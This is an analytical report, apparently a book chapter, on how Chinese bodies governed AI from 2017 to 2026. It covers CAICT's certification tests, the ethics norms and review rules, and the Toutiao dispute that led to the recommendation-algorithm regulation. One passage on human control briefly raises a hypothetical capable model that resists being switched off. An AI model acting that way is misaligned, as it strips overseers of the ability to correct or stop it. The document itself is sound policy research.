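Little in the framework was specifically Chinese. In MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021), Sheehan listed its five characteristics: reliability and control, transparency and explainability, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusiveness. These matched the consulting firm Deloitte's framework almost exactly and were close to the definition used by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Sheehan was more interested in the fact that CAICT had already begun testing. He expected the first evaluations to be crude, because there was no settled way to measure qualities like explainability, but thought they could improve with time.

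In November 2021 CAICT, working with the alliance, issued the first trustworthy AI certificates for facial recognition systems. Sheehan (2022), in *China’s New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn’t Be Ignored*, describes the wider field as testing for three properties:

- **Robustness** is whether a system continues to work when conditions change or someone tries to fool it, for instance with a printed photograph of a face.
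- **Explainability** is whether people can find out why the system reached a result.
- **Bias** is whether it makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others.

He does not explain how the facial recognition tests measured these properties, which companies passed or how many failed. If every applicant passed, the certificate would provide no information about the product.

A certificate still had some practical value. The alliance and CAICT offered evaluations for many kinds of product, from software for building neural networks to turnstiles that recognise faces. As Sheehan explains, passing gave a company an idea of where regulation was going and something to show government buyers, who are important customers for facial recognition in China, though it did not give the company full legal protection.

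Sheehan's accounts mention no fees, so it is unclear who paid for the testing. It may have earned CAICT income, been subsidised by the state, or both. Testing probably gave companies a selling point, gave CAICT access to their products and a stronger claim to be the national authority on testing, and gave the industry ministry a role in AI governance without requiring it to issue a rule.

Sheehan suggested that the certificates could speed up technical progress, especially on making algorithms interpretable, if the tests were rigorous, but could otherwise become bureaucratic rent-seeking. In this kind of rent-seeking, an official body uses its position to collect money or influence without providing much in return.

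The institutional arrangements give some support to suspicions of rent-seeking. CAICT helped write the requirements, ran evaluations against them and led the alliance to which many potential applicants belonged. It also had an interest in making its tests hard to avoid. Luong and Arnold found that the alliance had argued that authoritative third-party platforms, such as itself, should lead the development of AI chip standards, rather than private companies. This does not prove that the certificates were worthless. Independent testers everywhere want their tests to become the norm, and buyers have reason to distrust a standard that a chip company has written for its own chips.

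The argument that this work built real technical capacity rests on what CAICT's staff learned. They had worked on product tests since 2017, and by 2020 they had practical experience of recommendation systems and deepfakes that the cyberspace regulator lacked. The regulator's rules later required companies to explain how their recommendation algorithms worked, and Sheehan thought the tools for judging those explanations would probably come from CAICT. In September 2023 the alliance founded a Safety and Security Governance Committee under Shi Lin, the CAICT director who had led the 2019 committee. That continuity suggests the earlier work was useful training for the institute, though it is much less certain that it benefited the people filmed by certified cameras.

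By January 2022 the ministry's leadership had yet to publish a policy on trustworthy AI, which Sheehan saw as the main sign to watch for in judging how much support the programme had. CAICT continued its work, and its *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (2022), published that April, made trustworthiness and safety one of three main themes, alongside innovation and engineering. The ministry's measures on AI ethics followed in 2026.

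### What the tests could measure

These tests started from a particular product and its purpose, and the method works well when that purpose is known in advance. For example, if a turnstile should admit employees and keep out strangers, a tester can collect photographs, count the mistakes and compare the result with a required score. The action plan's targets and the requirements for news recommendation both take this form.

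A general model is harder to test in this way because its makers don't know everything it can do. Someone worried about severe misuse would want to know whether a model could find unknown flaws in widely used software, for example, even if the company sold it as a writing assistant. Testing for that means setting tasks unrelated to the product's purpose and trying hard to get the model's best possible performance. A model could be robust, explainable and fair in its advertised use and still have a dangerous ability that no one had looked for.

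No known output of the action plan, the Cyberspace Technical Committee or the early trustworthy AI programme measured abilities of this kind. The action plan did call for evaluating the "intelligence levels" of AI products, a phrase broad enough to include general ability, but the ministry applied it to its chosen products and services. In the 2021 white paper, CAICT and JD advised caution in research on artificial general intelligence, so they evidently knew that more general systems might bring different dangers. But their advice was about how to conduct research, and it included no test that officials could use to determine when a model had become dangerous.

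The industry ministry's remit partly explains this, since its institutes built tests to match its view of AI as a range of products. The market also encouraged this approach. Luong and Arnold sorted the alliance's 158 AI-only companies and put just 2 percent in the category of general-purpose tools and frameworks. The figure understates interest in general systems because it excludes large, diversified members such as Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei. But most of the specialist companies that might seek a CAICT certificate were selling products with a specific use.

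Ministry remits alone do not easily explain CAICT's five characteristics, which closely resembled those in the Deloitte and OECD frameworks. Neither organization had to fit into China's division of ministries. People in much of the world were then asking whether AI products were reliable, fair and explainable, and CAICT followed that discussion closely. China might well have ended up with similar tests in 2021 even if Beijing had divided authority differently.

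CAICT and the alliance have since begun to test large models directly. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) that the alliance presented AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 in February 2026. The system evaluates safety on a platform built for testing large models. At the same meeting, an industry ministry official still described manufacturing as the main area for applying AI.

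## The science ministry's ethics principles and ethics review

While CAICT tested products that companies had already built, the science ministry dealt mainly with researchers. From 2019, it tried to influence their work by gathering experts to write ethical principles for AI and by promoting ethics review, in which a committee inside a university, institute or company examines sensitive projects before they begin.

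### The expert committee and its eight principles

The ministry set up the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee in March 2019 to research policy and look for areas of international cooperation. Its chair was Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who already sat on the advisory committee for the 2017 plan. According to the official announcement of the expert committee's principles, the plan's implementation office inside the ministry formally founded the committee.

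DigiChina lists seven members, five academics and two company executives. The academics were Xue, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The executives were Zhou Bowen of JD.com and Yin Qi of the facial recognition company Megvii. None of the members came from the cyberspace regulator or the industry ministry.

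The committee collected suggestions online and consulted outside experts. The investor and AI scientist Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. On 17 June 2019 it published eight principles for "responsible AI":

- **Harmony and friendliness:** AI should serve human welfare and conform to human values, and nobody should use it maliciously.
- **Fairness and justice:** developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
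- **Inclusivity and sharing:** the benefits should reach poorer regions and disadvantaged people, without data monopolies.
- **Respect for privacy:** people should be able to withdraw permission to use their data.
- **Safety and controllability:** systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and resistant to tampering.
- **Shared responsibility:** developers, users and beneficiaries should each know what they answer for.
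- **Open collaboration:** countries, disciplines and organisations should work together on governance.
- **Agile governance:** rules should keep up with the technology and cover a product's whole life.

Two other Chinese bodies had issued similar texts in the previous three weeks. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published the Beijing AI Principles, and the industry alliance led by CAICT released a draft pledge on self-discipline. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* (2021) describes the committee's version as having the most official standing of the three.

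Much of the list would fit into a European or American ethics code, but some of the words have a different political meaning in China. The first principle makes "societal security" a precondition for developing AI. MERICS takes this to mean keeping society stable by putting collective wellbeing, as the Party defines it, ahead of individual freedom. It also suggests that "human-machine harmony" might be meant to prepare the public for more monitoring by AI. This second reading is less persuasive, because the phrase may simply come from Zeng, who had already written a set of principles on harmony between people and machines that drew on Chinese philosophy.

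The eighth principle includes a call for continued research on "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". This is much clearer than the undefined "robot alienation" in the 2017 plan, and it plainly covers frontier-model risk. The committee knew in 2019 that more capable systems might bring new dangers, but it did not describe them or make any organisation responsible for studying them. Xue gave more immediate examples at the time, telling China Daily that AI had raised problems of data privacy, machine ethics, safety and misuse, such as spreading misinformation through deepfake videos.

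### The Ethical Norms of September 2021

On 25 September 2021 the committee published a more detailed document, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence. Its 25 articles contain six basic norms and 18 specific ones. The basic norms concern human welfare, fairness and justice, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and knowledge of ethics. Of the specific norms, four are for researchers and developers, four for suppliers, five for users, and five for people who manage AI, including officials who make policy.

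Under the norm on controllability, people should be free to refuse an AI service, and to stop dealing with an AI or suspend its operation at any time. In the translation in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the norm ends with "Ensure that AI is always under human control." The next norm begins "Insist that humans are the ultimately responsible entities." Another English version, AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has "meaningful human control", a phrase familiar from debates about autonomous weapons, but the Chinese text has no word for "meaningful".

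The committee probably had ordinary cases in mind, since most of the norm is about what a customer may refuse or abandon, though a reader today might connect it with a powerful model that resists being switched off. Under a separate article, suppliers should monitor their systems, prevent systemic failures and be ready to help others intervene. These measures would also be useful in an emergency with a very capable model, but the committee did not explain what counts as losing control or how a developer would notice.

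The document also named no one to enforce the norms. The committee made itself responsible for explaining them and guiding their use, and CSET points out that the document contains no penalties. Researchers were to practise "self-discipline" and examine their own work. The version in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, has "self-censorship" here, which is a possible translation of the Chinese phrase but a misleading one, since the article is about checking research against ethical standards. AGORA also mistakenly lists the norms as proposed, although their last article puts them into effect on publication.

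The norms influenced later rules, and over several years the advice of the committee's seven experts reached documents with more authority. In December 2024 Chongqing's science and technology bureau cited the norms as a basis for its guide to ethics review. The guide covers the management, research, supply and use of AI, the same four activities as in the norms. Sheehan also finds the committee's language in China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a diplomatic statement from 2023.

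### How ethics review spread from medicine to AI

The scientist He Jiankui made ethics review a national political issue in November 2018, when he announced the birth in China of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Investigators later found that he had forged his ethics approval. The case showed that a researcher could get around a system that relied on each institution to check its own staff.

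In 2019 the leadership approved a plan for a National Science and Technology Ethics Commission. The science ministry runs the commission's secretariat, which gave it a central role in the field. In *企业或需自设伦理委员会* (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun place this plan first in a series of policies that widened ethics review from the life sciences and medicine to research in general, and connect the change to progress in both gene editing and AI.

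The He case also influenced the detailed rules the ministry issued in 2023. Those rules require a second review for basic research that alters human eggs, sperm or early embryos, and the first offence they list is obtaining approval by fraud or forgery. AI came under a review system whose main purpose was to protect patients, volunteers and laboratory animals.

### From the 2021 draft to the 2022 opinions

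On 28 July 2021 the ministry's department for research supervision published draft guiding opinions on science and technology ethics. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version on 20 March 2022. CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025), a translation of the draft, describes the two versions as very similar, but some of the differences matter.

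| Matter | Draft, July 2021 | Final opinions, March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National ethics commission | The "highest" body for advice, review, regulation and coordination | Guides, coordinates and promotes the system |
| Research that needs a committee's approval | Work with high ethical risks to humans or laboratory animals | Work involving humans or laboratory animals |
| List of high-risk research | Officials should study the idea | The commission should draw up the list, and researchers must register such work |
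| Check on the committees' decisions | No separate expert check | Experts review the results for high-risk work |
| Bans for offenders | Temporary or permanent, from state-funded projects or from the research itself | Temporary, from state-funded projects |
| Priorities for new laws | "Key areas" | Life sciences, medicine and AI, by 2025 |

The final text is therefore stricter about which projects need approval but more lenient toward people who break the rules. It also lowers the status of the national commission, perhaps because other ministries did not want a body whose secretariat was the science ministry to have the highest authority over their research. This is a guess, since no account of the negotiations is public.

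The translator's note in CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) describes the change of title from "guiding opinions" to "opinions" as a downgrade in authority. The change of issuer probably mattered more. A department of one ministry wrote the draft, but the central offices of the Party and the government issued the final version and instructed all regions and departments to carry it out.

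Both versions name life sciences, medicine and AI as the fields that most need attention. Organisations working in these fields had to set up ethics committees with enough independence to do their work. The committees would review and supervise research and advise researchers. An organisation without a suitable committee could ask another organisation's committee to do the review.

It is less clear which AI companies needed a committee. In CSET's English translation of the 2022 opinions, the duty applies to organisations that work in the three fields *or* do ethically sensitive research. Its translation of the 2023 rules uses *and* instead, which would exempt an AI company whose research is not sensitive. The difference may come only from the translation.

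The opinions give social stability a prominent place. They forbid research that endangers "societal security, public security, biological security, or ecological security" before they mention harm to human life, health and dignity. The ministry's draft used the same order, so the Party's general office did not introduce it. If "societal security" means roughly what MERICS thinks, the science ministry put stability first without prompting from the cyberspace regulator.

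Projects needed a committee's approval only if they involved humans or laboratory animals, not because they risked a harm on the forbidden list. All projects were supposed to have an ethical risk assessment or a review. Training a language model on text from the internet does not involve humans or animals in the ordinary sense, so in 2022 an AI laboratory could have been required to form a committee and assess its risks without clearly needing the committee's approval to train a model.

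### The 2023 measures and the second review

The science ministry and nine other bodies turned the opinions into working rules with the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews. They completed the text on 7 September 2023, published it on 8 October and put it into effect on 1 December. According to the ministry's notice, the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party body that the ministry had recently begun to serve, gave its consent. The other issuers included the industry ministry, the health commission, the ministries of education and agriculture, and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, but not the cyberspace regulator.

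These measures closed much of the gap for AI. As translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), they require review of research that uses personal information, as many AI projects do. They also require review of work that does not directly involve people or animals but may create ethical risks to life and health, the environment, public order or sustainable development.

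The procedure is close to that of a hospital ethics committee. The head of a project submits a plan, an ethical risk assessment and an emergency plan. The committee has at least seven members, including specialists in ethics and law and people from outside the organisation. At least five must attend, two-thirds of those present must agree, and the decision normally takes no more than 30 days. For work on algorithms, the committee checks whether the design is fair, transparent, reliable and controllable. It then reviews the project at least once a year and can suspend or end it.

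Seven kinds of research also need a second review by outside experts. Three of them involve AI:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithmic models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social awareness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

After its own committee approves such a project, the organisation applies to a provincial authority or to the ministry responsible for its industry. That authority appoints a panel of at least five experts, none of whom may sit on the original committee. Two-thirds of the panel must agree before the project can go ahead. The organisation then registers the project on a national platform run by the science ministry, and its own committee checks the work at least every six months.

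The list includes an item on public opinion even though the science ministry led the work and the cyberspace regulator did not sign. This suggests that the regulator's leadership was not the only reason Chinese AI policy focused on public opinion. However, the item's wording closely follows the regulator's December 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms. The ministry may have copied a category that officials already used, in which case the regulator's remit still influenced the list indirectly.

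The item on autonomous systems comes closest to covering loss of human control. It would naturally cover a self-driving car or a machine that chooses medical treatment, because these operate in dangerous settings. A general model that can write software or answer questions about chemistry fits the item poorly because it has no single setting. Such a model could still need a second review if it might influence public opinion. The experts could then ask about other dangers, but nothing in the list would prompt them to.

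The measures also let an organisation skip the second review if its project already needs another form of government approval and that process includes ethical requirements. For online services, this could return the decision to the cyberspace regulator.

### The industry ministry takes over AI ethics

The industry ministry led work on the next set of rules, which dealt with AI alone. It published a draft with ten other bodies on 7 August 2025, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The Chinese text of the final measures is dated 20 March 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026) gives the same date for their adoption, although Sheehan dates the final rule to 2025. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* (2026) gives 2 April as the publication date, and Xinhua's *China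 issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported the ministry's announcement on 3 April.

The industry ministry seems to have replaced the science ministry as the lead on the final document. It comes first in the list of ten issuers at the end of SESEC's article, and the document carries its number. The science ministry is fourth on that list, although the article's opening sentence names it first. The cyberspace regulator signed this time, in eighth place. It was second on the draft, which it signed as the office of its Party commission. It may have moved down only because the final list ranks it under its state name, so the change is poor evidence that it lost influence.

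No published document explains why the lead changed. One likely cause is the science ministry's 2023 reorganisation, after which, as Sheehan notes, it was less involved in domestic regulation. But the ministry's ethics policies had already prepared for such a transfer. The 2022 opinions made each ministry responsible for research ethics in its own industry, and the 2023 measures allowed those ministries to write more detailed rules. In February 2023, a month before the reorganisation, the health commission had already issued such rules for medicine and the life sciences, with the science ministry as co-issuer, as the Han Kun lawyers record.

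So the transfer looks more like delegation than a defeat for the science ministry, which still guides research ethics nationally. The industry ministry, working with others, is responsible for AI ethics, and the two ministries jointly maintain the list of AI projects that need a second review. The industry ministry's science and technology department, explaining the measures in *加强人工智能科技伦理治理* (2026), describes the 2023 rules as the general basis and its own as an adaptation of them to AI.

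The adaptation resembles the industry ministry's usual work. Its second chapter, which comes before the rules on review, covers services and promotion, including standards, testing, certification, advice for small companies and training. The science ministry's measures had no such chapter. Local authorities may set up service centres that review projects for fee-paying and other clients, but a centre may not do both the first and second reviews of the same project. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the industry ministry began trying out the system in May 2026 in provinces with pilot zones for the AI industry. The methods changed when responsibility moved between the ministries, which supports the view that a ministry's remit affects how its officials approach a problem.

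The list of dangers changed much less. The same three kinds of AI project still need a second review. The full translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) lists public order second among the five concerns that bring a project under the measures, after human dignity and before life and health. It was fourth in the draft. The order is weak evidence of priorities, but it gives no sign that the industry ministry cared less about stability than the bodies that came before it.

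Another change from the draft matters more for frontier-model risk. The draft required applicants to assess the dangers of "intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, but the final version mentions only its expected application, so applicants no longer have an explicit duty to raise misuse. Reviewers may still ask about it, since they must weigh a project's risks against its benefits and check that users can intervene in a system and that it copes with extreme conditions.

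The waiver also became more specific. Projects may skip the second review if they already need registration or approval under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI, and that process covers ethics. The ministry's department says this will reduce the burden on companies. For many of the best-known AI services, the cyberspace regulator's procedures could therefore replace the outside experts' review.

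### How light the science ministry's approach was

The science ministry's 2021 norms were lighter than the cyberspace regulator's binding rules and CAICT's product tests. The ministry asked companies and researchers to supervise themselves, but MERICS found in 2021 that few Chinese technology companies had turned their ethical commitments into definite procedures. Megvii, whose executive Yin Qi sat on the governance committee, was one of the few with an internal ethics committee, but one of the foreign experts it listed as a member said he had never joined.

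Ethics review has some of the same weakness. The organisation that wants to do the research appoints the committee, pays its costs and is mainly responsible for investigating violations. In *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* (2025), the legal scholar Zhao Jingwu concludes that reviews in China are often a formality. He blames unclear thinking about what AI ethics review is for, which has left its scope, standards and procedures vague. He would require committees only for sensitive research and use their findings, together with security assessments, to decide what further controls a project needs.

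Geopolitechs views the 2026 system more favourably, comparing it to the continuing supervision of medicines and medical research, but this seems too generous. A new medicine needs a state regulator's approval before it goes on sale, while most AI projects need only the approval of the developer's own committee or of a centre the developer has hired. SESEC also notes that the 2026 measures set no penalties of their own and rely on those in existing laws.

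Under the 2022 opinions, a researcher who broke the rules could have to return a grant, lose awards and professional certificates, and be barred from state-funded projects for a period. Party members and public employees also faced discipline. These penalties were serious for a university scientist but much less so for a company that did not depend on state grants.

Ethics review was also the three bodies' only instrument before 2023 that applied to development itself. The cyberspace regulator's rules covered services offered to the public, and CAICT's certificates covered products that companies chose to submit. An ethics committee could examine a project at the planning stage and reject it. In principle this is the right time to catch a dangerous system, since a model can do damage inside a laboratory, or after thieves copy it, even if it is never offered to the public.

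In practice the power was new and incomplete. The 2022 opinions left approval optional for most AI projects, and detailed procedures came only in December 2023. Reviewing a plan also works less well for a general model than for a medical trial. Doctors can usually list a trial's likely harms in advance, but developers often discover what a large model can do only after training it. The 2023 measures partly address this by requiring researchers to report changes in risk, which can lead to a new review.

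A committee would still have needed a way to find out whether a model had dangerous abilities. CAICT's early tests did not measure these, and the science ministry did not ask for research into better tests in its ethics documents before 2023. The industry ministry has been responsible for both AI testing and AI ethics review since 2026, but its measures do not require a committee to see dangerous-capability test results before approving a project.

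## The cyberspace regulator's rules on recommendation algorithms

The cyberspace regulator's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. They were China's first binding rules on algorithms, and they grew out of a dispute over a news app.

### The dispute over Toutiao

ByteDance, the company that later created TikTok, launched the news app Jinri Toutiao ("Today's Headlines") in 2012. The app uses each reader's clicks to choose which stories to show next. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China, and a year later it had 120 million daily users, according to Laskai's *Arguing with Robots*. A Chinese friend told Laskai that the app's biggest appeal was that it filtered out state media.

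In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, gave a long interview to the business magazine Caijing. Sheehan's 2024 study of the regulation's history traces the start of the trouble to this interview. Zhang said that the algorithm's only purpose was to match people with things that interested them, whether high-minded or vulgar. He did not want to teach users any values, and he denied that Toutiao was a media company or needed an editor-in-chief. Earlier that year Xi Jinping had demanded that official media serve the Party. Zhang probably thought that such demands did not apply to his platform.

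The Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, answered on 23 December without naming Toutiao. Its editorial argued that the age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more, and that someone had to guide public opinion in order to defuse social conflicts.

It returned to the subject on 6 July 2017 with a commentary called "News Must Not Be Hijacked By Algorithms", translated by China Media Project (2017), a group that studies Chinese media. Much of it reads like a journalist's complaint. The writer accepted that algorithms made reporters pay more attention to readers, but thought news apps rewarded horrific stories and had become bland and narrow. He urged traditional media to protect their "independent spirits". China Media Project suspected a further worry, that readers could now filter out the messages the authorities wanted them to absorb.

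The newspaper's website then attacked recommendation algorithms each day from 18 to 20 September. The first article blamed vulgar content on algorithms replacing human editors, and the second warned that readers were trapped in an "information cocoon" without other viewpoints. The third accused Toutiao of infringing copyright and asked the government to improve its regulations.

Some of these complaints were fair. An employee of another news app told Sheehan that whenever the number of monthly users began to fall, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds. The evidence for information cocoons is weaker. Zhang Yuze, in *algorithms are not the culprit behind a polarised public*, cites foreign research that blames polarisation mainly on politicians, partisan media and deep social and economic divisions. He adds that pushing people toward opposing views can make their own views more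 extreme.

The Party had its own reason to dislike personalised news. Since 1949 it had largely decided which stories were prominent, and even after private websites appeared, it could hold a person responsible for featuring a story. Toutiao used software to choose stories and showed every reader a different selection.

Officials began with punishments. In December 2017 the cyberspace regulator made Toutiao stop updating for 12 hours, according to The China Project's *Bytedance*, and its Beijing branch lectured the app's managers at a meeting. Two days later, Toutiao replaced its social news channel with one named after Xi's "new era". ByteDance held a public event in January 2018 where an engineer explained how the algorithm worked, but in March state television accused the app of showing dubious medical advertisements.

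On 4 April 2018 the national broadcasting regulator criticised Toutiao for lacking licences and streaming immoral programmes. Five days later app stores removed Toutiao and three other news apps, on an order that Sheehan attributes to the cyberspace regulator. SCMP, the Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Toutiao was gone from the stores for three weeks, although existing users could still use it. On 10 April the broadcasting regulator ordered ByteDance to close its joke-sharing app, Neihan Duanzi, permanently.

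Zhang apologised at about four the next morning. In his letter, translated by China Media Project, he wrote that the company had relied too much on technology and had failed to see that socialist values must guide it. He promised to distribute more material from official media, strengthen the "editor-in-chief responsibility system" and raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Sixteen months after the interview, he had accepted almost everything People's Daily had asked for.

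People's Daily targeted the app, and defined the problem as one of guiding opinion, a year before the regulator's first known penalty against it. This order matters for judging how much influence the regulator's remit had. Two agencies then punished the same company within days of each other, and in April 2018 it was still unclear which of them would make the lasting rules.

### The content rules of December 2019

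On 15 December 2019, the cyberspace regulator signed its first general rules for online content that covered recommendation algorithms. They took effect on 1 March 2020. The rules, translated by Hao (2019) as *Provisions on the Ecological Governance of Network Information Contents*, sort content into three groups. The state encourages material that explains Xi's thought, publicises Party policy or promotes unity and stability. It bans material such as subversion, rumours that disturb social order, and pornography. Platforms must resist a middle group of "adverse" content, which includes exaggerated headlines, gossip about scandals and sexual innuendo. Several of the adverse types match the complaints about Toutiao.

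The rules apply these groups of content to 13 kinds of prominent position on a service, including home pages, pop-up windows, trending searches and the recommendation areas of shopping sites. Platforms may not put adverse content there, and the rules encourage them to show the approved kind. A company that personalises its feed must build its recommendation model to meet these requirements, and must also provide for human intervention and user choice.

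In effect, the regulator applied the idea of a newspaper's front page to software. It did not explain what a user's choice meant in practice, and it wrote mostly about types of content and little about how an algorithm should work. Sheehan sees the rules as a crude preview of the later regulation.

### How recommendation algorithms reached the Central Committee's list

In December 2020 the Party's Central Committee published an outline for building a "rule of law society" by 2025. Its paragraph on internet law, in DigiChina's *Implementation Outline for the Construction of a Rule of Law Society (2020-2025)* (2020), calls for standards and management rules for live streaming, independent online publishers, question-and-answer sites, and new technologies such as "algorithmic recommendations" and "deep fakes". It also calls for a personal information law, rules to protect children online and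 better protection of critical networks.

Sheehan calls this a success for the cyberspace regulator's "policy entrepreneurship", meaning that an agency promotes an issue until its superiors adopt it. Between 2017 and 2020 the regulator punished the best-known company, wrote rules that touched on the problem and asked the AI industry alliance to study the technology. By then it was the natural agency to handle both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. It also had reasons to want the Central Committee to name them in the outline, which gave it a mandate to write full regulations and made it harder for another ministry to object that the subject was outside its remit.

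Sheehan cites no record of who wrote the phrase into the outline, so this account rests mainly on the sequence of events. The sequence is persuasive because much of the paragraph describes work the regulator was already doing. It also suggests that priorities moved in both directions between the Party and the regulator. The Party's newspaper drew attention to news feeds, the regulator developed a programme to regulate them, and the Central Committee then approved it.

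The outline covers AI itself separately. The Central Committee wanted standards to provide more guidance on the research, development and use of big data, cloud computing and AI, but it named no danger from AI beyond the two online uses. An agency worried about the most capable systems could have tried to add them to the list, as the cyberspace regulator seems to have done with its own concerns, but there is no sign in the outline that any agency did.

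### What the regulation requires

The regulator published a draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. Its Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have led the drafting. Its officials relied on outside lawyers and engineers, and more than a hundred experts may contribute to a single regulation of this kind, according to Sheehan. During the same months, the regulator and eight other bodies issued general guidance on algorithms. The regulator adopted the final text at a meeting on 16 November, and the heads of four agencies signed it on 31 December: the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law.

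The regulation covers five kinds of algorithm that provide information to users: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise a feed, rank or select items, filter search results, or dispatch work and make decisions. The last kind includes software that assigns orders to delivery riders. The regulation does not use the term "artificial intelligence".

The table lists the main duties, based on DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The last column shows whether the regulation sets its own fine for a breach or leaves the penalty to other laws.

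| Subject | What providers must do | Own fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Promote "mainstream" values and use manual intervention on front pages, trending lists and pop-ups | No |
| News | Hold a permit, generate no fake news, and carry news only from approved sources | No |
| User profiles | Keep illegal or harmful keywords out of the interests used to target people | Yes |
| Addiction | Avoid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending | Yes |
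| Manipulation | Create no fake accounts, likes or shares, and do not rig rankings | Yes |
| Users' choice | Offer results that ignore personal traits, or an off switch, and let users choose or delete their tags | Yes |
| Explanation | Explain an algorithm that has a major influence on a user's rights | Yes |
| Prices | Make no unreasonable differences in price based on a customer's habits | No |
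| Competition | Place no unreasonable restrictions on other online services | No |
| Workers | Protect pay and rest, and improve the algorithms for orders, pay and hours | No |

A company that violates a duty punishable by a fine first gets a warning and a deadline to correct the violation. If it refuses, or the violation is serious, officials can suspend its updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, which is very little for a large platform. Three weeks outside the app stores would cost ByteDance far more, a penalty the regulator had already imposed in 2018 without this regulation.

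The fines also changed during drafting. In DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), the highest fine was 30,000 yuan. The draft fined companies that neglected mainstream values on their front pages, but left penalties for breaking the off-switch rule to other laws. The final text reversed this, so companies faced a specific penalty for ignoring a user's choice to turn recommendations off. This change doesn't show that officials had come to care more about users than about propaganda, since they could still punish content under other laws.

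Other changes favoured companies. The final version dropped the draft's ban on "discriminatory or biased" user tags. The draft also let users demand an explanation and a remedy if they believed an algorithm had seriously affected them. The final version requires the company to explain and accept liability "according to the law", but gives users no separate right to a remedy. But the drafters also added protection for elderly users and required companies to have a system for ethics review, the science ministry's preferred method.

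The off switch attracted the most attention in China. A commentary published in English as CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* welcomed it as a world first but expected the rules to be hard to put into practice. One difficulty is finding the switch. Amap's *高德算法原理说明*, a notice from Alibaba's map service, directs users through "My", "Settings", "About Amap" and "Privacy settings", and suggests contacting customer service if they still cannot find it.

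### The riders and the market regulator

The regulation's protections for workers, which look out of place in rules about news feeds, came from a magazine article. In September 2020 Renwu published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", a long investigation of Meituan and Ele.me, which shared 98 percent of China's food delivery market. About 6 million people delivered food, many of them migrants from the countryside without proper contracts. Algorithms set their routes, deadlines and pay, and the companies kept reducing the time allowed as they competed with each other. Riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic to avoid being late. The magazine described one rider who died under a bus after starting across a junction a few seconds before the light changed.

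The reporters drew on years of research by Chinese sociologists, who had surveyed riders and studied how the platforms managed them. Other figures supported their account. Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reported that the average delivery took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016. In Shanghai, 117 road accidents involving couriers and food delivery killed 9 people and injured 134 in 2017.

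The article spread quickly. Ele.me responded by letting customers agree to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of flexible time. Critics replied that this moved the burden onto customers. In July 2021 the State Council called for better algorithms for assigning orders and setting pay. On 26 July the market regulator, the cyberspace regulator and five other agencies told platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm" when setting deadlines. Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021) reports that the guidelines also asked for insurance and incomes above the minimum wage, and that in September Meituan published details of how it set delivery times.

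Advisers who helped draft the algorithm regulation told Sheehan that the Renwu article and the outcry had led to the clause on workers. Sheehan lists the clause among the changes made after the draft, but the August draft already contained a shorter version. The final text added workers' rights to pay and rest.

None of the four signatories was responsible for labour policy, so the cyberspace regulator went beyond its formal duties, as it had in the DiDi case. It monitors and censors online discussion, which makes it unusually alert to public anger, and in this case that alertness led it to address a risk of death and injury. Frontier-model risk had no equivalent of the 2020 Renwu article, which had identifiable victims and millions of angry readers.

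The competition clause has a more bureaucratic origin. The cyberspace regulator issued the draft alone, but the market regulator also signed the final version, which added a separate article against monopolistic conduct and unreasonable restrictions on other services. Sheehan and DigiChina both connect the new article to the new signatory. The market regulator was then campaigning against the large platforms, and the cyberspace regulator may have accepted its clause to get its signature.

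This addition was also smaller than it appears. The draft already prohibited "improper competition" and "self-preferencing", in which a platform ranks its own products above those of rivals. The final version kept the ban on improper competition but deleted the one on self-preferencing. The market regulator's involvement made competition more prominent in the rule but did not make every part of it stricter.

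### The algorithm registry

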